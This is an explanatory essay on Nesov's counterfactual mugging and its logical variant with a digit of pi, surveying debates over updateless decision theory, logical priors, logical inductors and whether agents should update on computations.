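Omega, the trustworthy being from the calculator puzzle, tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She had never heard of this arrangement and will never meet Omega again. Vladimir Nesov published the puzzle in 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*. Demski and Garrabrant consider it equivalent to their card game, in which Alice does better by keeping a low card hidden.

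### Why a plan made in advance pays

Before the toss, someone who would pay has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, so she expects

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If Omega is infallible, someone who would refuse expects to win nothing. If Omega's predictions are right 99.9% of the time, payers expect $4,945 and refusers expect $5. Paying is the better plan whenever the accuracy is above 50.5%.

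Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying seems absurd, because the woman would be $100 poorer and nothing else would change. Causal and evidential theorists both refuse, although before the toss both would have signed a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing. Omega gives nobody the chance to sign one, but an updateless agent pays as if she had.

A commenter on Nesov's post uses a lottery story to make paying seem more natural. The organisers sell $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. When only two are left, they come to a woman's house while she is out, and her neighbour Bob buys one for her. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Many people would say she owes it to him. But Bob is a friend who might do her more favours, and he spent his own money on her behalf, whereas Omega has spent nothing.

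A symmetrical version of the puzzle removes luck. However the coin lands, Omega asks the woman for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. She always gains $9,900 if she would pay in both cases, and nothing if she would refuse in both.

### Replacing the coin with a digit

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000, but only to someone it predicted would pay if the digit was even. Suppose the woman hadn't worked out the digit beforehand and gave even and odd a probability of one half each, as Garrabrant and colleagues' forecaster eventually would for digits in which it can find no pattern. A plan to pay then again had an expected value of $4,950.

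*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, argues for treating the digit exactly like a coin. It builds on a problem from Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory. An agent has to write a program that will face Omega's offer about the millionth digit of pi. She can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and its gains and losses will be hers. She only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. This is an excellent bet if she considers odd and even equally likely, so she makes the program pay. If the digit is even, the program will hand over $100 despite having a proof that it could never have won anything.

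The post also explains why this is hard to accept. For the program, being asked to pay because the digit is even is like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. To keep paying, it must forever use the probabilities its author gave to mathematical statements when she knew less. After a coin toss, the woman can at least tell herself that the coin could have landed heads, but the program has no such consolation because the digit could not have been odd.

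One commenter on the post defends refusing to pay by comparing boxes with calculators. Opening a box shows an agent which of several possible worlds she is in, and a good plan already covers all of them. Working calculators show the same answer in every possible world, so the answer changes her view of all those worlds and of how good the plan was. On this view, a proof that the digit is even shows that the plan to pay was always going to lose $100. The commenter tentatively concludes that she shouldn't pay, but adds that there is no clear line between calculators and boxes. Another commenter imagines a fact locked in a safe that the agent can open only by solving a mathematical problem. Until she solves it, not knowing the contents feels just like not knowing the solution.

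The argument about writing a program shows only that someone who expects Omega's offer, and hasn't yet calculated the digit, should arrange to pay. Someone who learned the digit before hearing of the offer had no chance to do so. The argument applies to her only if she should also honour commitments that she would have made but didn't. It has the same limitation when the bet is on a coin toss, and updateless agents pay in both cases.

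### What Omega has to predict

If the digit is odd, Omega must predict what the woman would have done if it had been even and she had checked it. A commenter on the 2012 post objects that this question has no answer, because a correct check of an odd digit can only show that it is odd. Omega could instead suppose that her check wrongly showed an even digit, but it would then be predicting how she responds to a mistake.

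Nesov proposed that Omega edit a copy of her decision procedure. Wherever the procedure calculates whether the digit is even, Omega replaces the result with "yes" and sees whether the edited copy pays. One critic asked how Omega could do this for a bet on whether 0 is even, and concluded that the result would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's method. Nesov replied that the parity of a distant digit is easy to change in isolation because it affects little else in a person's thinking. The parity of a small number affects far more, so he thought that edit would be harder but still possible.

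Other participants in the 2012 discussion suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses" are both true in ordinary logic, because the digit is not even. But one of them might have a short proof based on her decision procedure, while proving the other might require calculating a million digits of pi. Omega would use the statement with the shorter proof.

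This method works only if the digit is harder to work out than her behaviour. One participant thinks this limit may be appropriate, since nobody would commit to paying on a fact she could already see was against her. But then whether a mathematical fact can serve as a coin depends on who is calculating. The millionth digit of pi might serve as a coin for a person but be as obvious as 2 + 2 to a fast computer. Soares and Fallenstein think a satisfactory formal version of updateless decision theory requires a deeper understanding of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

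How Omega chose the digit also matters. If it looked for an even one before making the offer, it can collect $100 from every payer without risking $10,000, and one half is the wrong probability. Omega can avoid this suspicion by choosing the digit by a random draw. The woman's uncertainty is then partly empirical. She can imagine that the draw had picked a different digit, just as she can imagine the coin landing heads, without imagining any change to pi.

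### A program that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the woman knows the terms of the bet and, before Omega says anything, runs a program to find the digit's parity. The program errs at random in a known share of runs. It prints "even", the parity for which she would have to pay. She can then commit to paying if asked.

If she updates on the printout and the program's accuracy is q, the commitment is worth

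(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100.

| Accuracy of the program | Value of committing after it prints "even" |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 90% | $910 |
| 99% | $1 |
| 99.9% | −$89.90 |
| 100% | −$100 |

The break-even accuracy is 10,000/10,100, or about 99.01%. The commitment is barely worth making if the program errs once in a hundred runs, and is a bad bet if it errs once in a thousand. Replacing the latter program with a perfect one changes the value by only about $10, so an agent who updates doesn't need a proof before she refuses the commitment.

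An agent who keeps her earlier probabilities still expects $4,950 from a plan to pay, however accurate the program is. But she could also plan in advance to pay only if the program prints "odd". Whether this is a better plan depends on what Omega does when the digit is odd. Omega might predict how she would respond to a request for $100 with the printout she actually has. Or it might imagine that the digit was even and that her program had run on that digit, in which case the program would almost certainly have printed "even".

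| Plan | If Omega considers her actual printout | If Omega imagines the run on an even digit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the program prints | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if it prints "odd" (99% accuracy) | $4,949.50 | $49.50 |
| Pay only if it prints "odd" (99.9% accuracy) | $4,994.95 | $4.95 |

If Omega considers her actual printout and the program is 99.9% accurate, the best plan is to refuse after "even". An agent who updates would also refuse. The two ways of choosing differ only if Omega imagines the run on an even digit. In that case, the updateless agent who sees "even" pays so that she would have won if the digit had been odd. The woman in Nesov's calculator puzzle also chooses on behalf of a counterpart with a different display.

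### The proposal to update only on computations

Some people want to pay Omega when the bet is on a coin toss but refuse when it is on a digit of pi that they can calculate. In February 2024, a commenter on a post by Martín Soto defended this combination, proposing that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and she could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. She would do badly if Omega often offered bets on digits, but the commenter doubted that this is common. If she expected such a bet, she could commit in advance, for instance by building another agent that would pay.

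Soto explains why an agent might not want to know a digit of pi. If she learns it and lets her choices depend on it, she can no longer win Omega's bet. But the digit may be useful elsewhere, for example if a quiz-show host asks for it. If she could foresee every use, she could plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when Omega appears, but usually she can't. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she can respond to it in whatever way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self knows very little when she has to decide which information to act on.

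Soto replied to the commenter that there is no sharp distinction between computational and empirical information, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Quine rejected the division between statements that are true purely because of their meaning and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He described our beliefs as a web that we test as a whole against experience, so we could in principle revise any of them, even a law of logic. Soto acknowledged that this might not matter in practice.

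He was more worried about bargaining. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who works out that her opponent will go straight should swerve to avoid a crash. If the opponent expects her to reason like this, he will go straight, so she may want to commit to going straight before she thinks about him at all. Working out what he will do is a computation, so an agent who always updates on computations may lose to one who doesn't. Soto added that committing in advance is not an easy remedy, because she would have to choose the commitment before thinking much about anything. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind.

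The commenter did not accept the argument from Quine. The commenter replied that an agent with a prior over possible universes and a channel for receiving observations can be defined as updating on her internal calculations but not on anything that arrives through the channel. Under this definition, if someone tells her a digit of pi, she has received an observation about a mathematical fact. The reply largely avoids Quine's objection because it classifies information by how it reaches the agent, while Quine was discussing what makes statements true.

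Another commenter drew the line by subject matter, separating questions that unlimited computing power could settle from those an agent can settle only by looking, such as how a coin landed.

### The same digit in the head and on a screen

These two ways of drawing the line lead to different recommendations for the woman's program. Suppose the digit is even and Omega is the kind that imagines the run on an even digit.

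| How she learns that the digit is even | If the line depends on the channel | If the line depends on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program in her head | Update and refuse | Update and refuse |
| She reads the result from a trusted computer | Don't update, and pay | Update and refuse |
| She reads it from a computer that errs once in 1,000 runs | Don't update, and pay | No clear answer |

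If she runs the program in her head, the calculation is internal and its subject is mathematical, so she refuses either way. If her mental arithmetic is also wrong one time in a thousand, a commitment to pay would be worth about −$90 to her, as it would be to someone who updated on the faulty computer's printout.

A trusted computer may carry out exactly the same steps and leave her just as confident, but she reads its result with her eyes, so under the channel definition she pays. If she then repeated the calculation in her head and got the same answer, she would have to switch to refusing. A long calculation on paper is also hard to classify, because she writes down intermediate results and reads them back later. If everything she reads is an observation, she has computed hardly anything herself, but if the paper is part of her calculation, the computer might be too. A person has no clear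 boundary like the one a designer can set for a machine with a fixed input port.

The faulty computer is a problem for the view that the line between computing and observing depends on subject matter. When it prints "even", she learns that either the digit is even or the computer has made an error. The parity is a mathematical fact and the error is an empirical one, and the printout doesn't let her separate them. If she updates on it, her new confidence depends partly on an observation about a physical machine, but if she doesn't, she ignores very good evidence about a mathematical question. The channel definition avoids this problem because any printout is an observation under it.

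So the commenter was right that the line can be made precise, at least for an agent with a well-defined input channel. But whether the agent hands over $100 may depend on where a calculation took place, even when its steps and reliability are the same. The rule also leaves her with a reason to avoid thinking. If she can't commit in advance, she does better in Omega's bet by leaving the digit to a computer, because she would refuse to pay if she worked it out in her head.

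### Attempts to preserve doubt about a digit

An agent who keeps paying in bets on digits needs lasting probabilities for mathematical statements, which the 2012 post calls a "logical prior". Researchers have found it hard to construct one. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt that gives every complete theory, even an inconsistent one, a "quality" between 0 and 1. The quality is the probability that the theory satisfies a random consistency condition, so consistent theories score 1. Each statement then gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. The attempt had problems when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

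Another attempt used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that are never given proofs. The agent would use a universal inductor's probabilities to choose a policy, and a separate process would compute the mathematical facts the policy acts on. Because the inductor was given no axioms of arithmetic, it seemed possible that it would stay uncertain about the digits of pi.

It didn't, because universal inductors favour sequences with short descriptions. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a million digits and then differs needs a longer description, because the description must also specify where the difference occurs. An inductor given a sequence that begins like pi therefore assigns a high probability to it continuing like pi. The inductor can be unsure which mathematical theory it is dealing with, but Omega's bet requires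 an agent who is unsure what a particular computation outputs.

Another proposal is to run an ordinary logical inductor for a short, fixed time, let it choose a program, and then follow that program. The program could pay Omega and still calculate a digit when a different bet rewarded knowing it. But a logical inductor's early prices can be very poor, so it might choose a terrible program. If it ran for longer, it might work out the digit first and choose a program that refuses to pay.

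### Being wrong about mathematics forever

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an essay from 2025, argues that an agent that never updates on logic might follow a bad strategy forever because its early probabilities about mathematics were poor. Suppose the agent began with a 99% probability that the millionth digit of pi was odd. It would then accept a version of Omega's bet in which it had to pay as much as $990,000 if the digit was even, for a prize of $10,000 if it was odd. It would still pay after a simple calculation had shown that the digit was even.

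The essay suggests that an agent should instead use evidential decision theory to choose its future policies, based on everything it currently knows. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". Such an agent would commit to paying if it expected a bet on a digit it hadn't calculated. If it learned the digit before hearing about the bet, it would refuse to pay. Its choice depends on what it knew when it made the commitment, so it doesn't have to classify the digit as a computation or an observation. But an agent that can freely modify itself might commit to its policies as soon as it exists, when it still knows almost nothing.

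*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a follow-up essay, extends the objection to ordinary coin tosses. It compares updateless choice to paying a tax in this universe for the benefit of universes that we know are not ours. In its example, Omega offers someone $10 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $1,000, but only if she would have turned down the $10. Turning it down is worth $500 on average, and taking it is worth $5. Even so, the essay leans towards taking the $10 if she heard about the bargain only after learning that the coin had landed tails. It recommends that artificial agents keep updating at least until they know as much as the people who build them, and that people who want to choose updatelessly start from a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know now.

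LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes a compromise in which an agent lets some of its probabilities change without fully updating on evidence, but it leaves open which changes to allow. Soto and Demski had met the same problem when they built a framework around logical inductors, and Soto reported that what to update on remained a free choice. In an essay for friends unconvinced by updateless decision theory, Demski concedes that the theory needs a prior and its supporters still have to say which mathematical truths that prior should include.

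The 2012 argument about writing a program assumed that a good decision theory shouldn't lead an agent to replace itself with one that reasons differently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents would keep their own way of deciding, including under several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which tries to weaken its assumptions, *Understanding Trust* proves that an updateless agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if it has coherent probabilities and is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent already knows every digit of pi, so it could never regard one as a fair coin.
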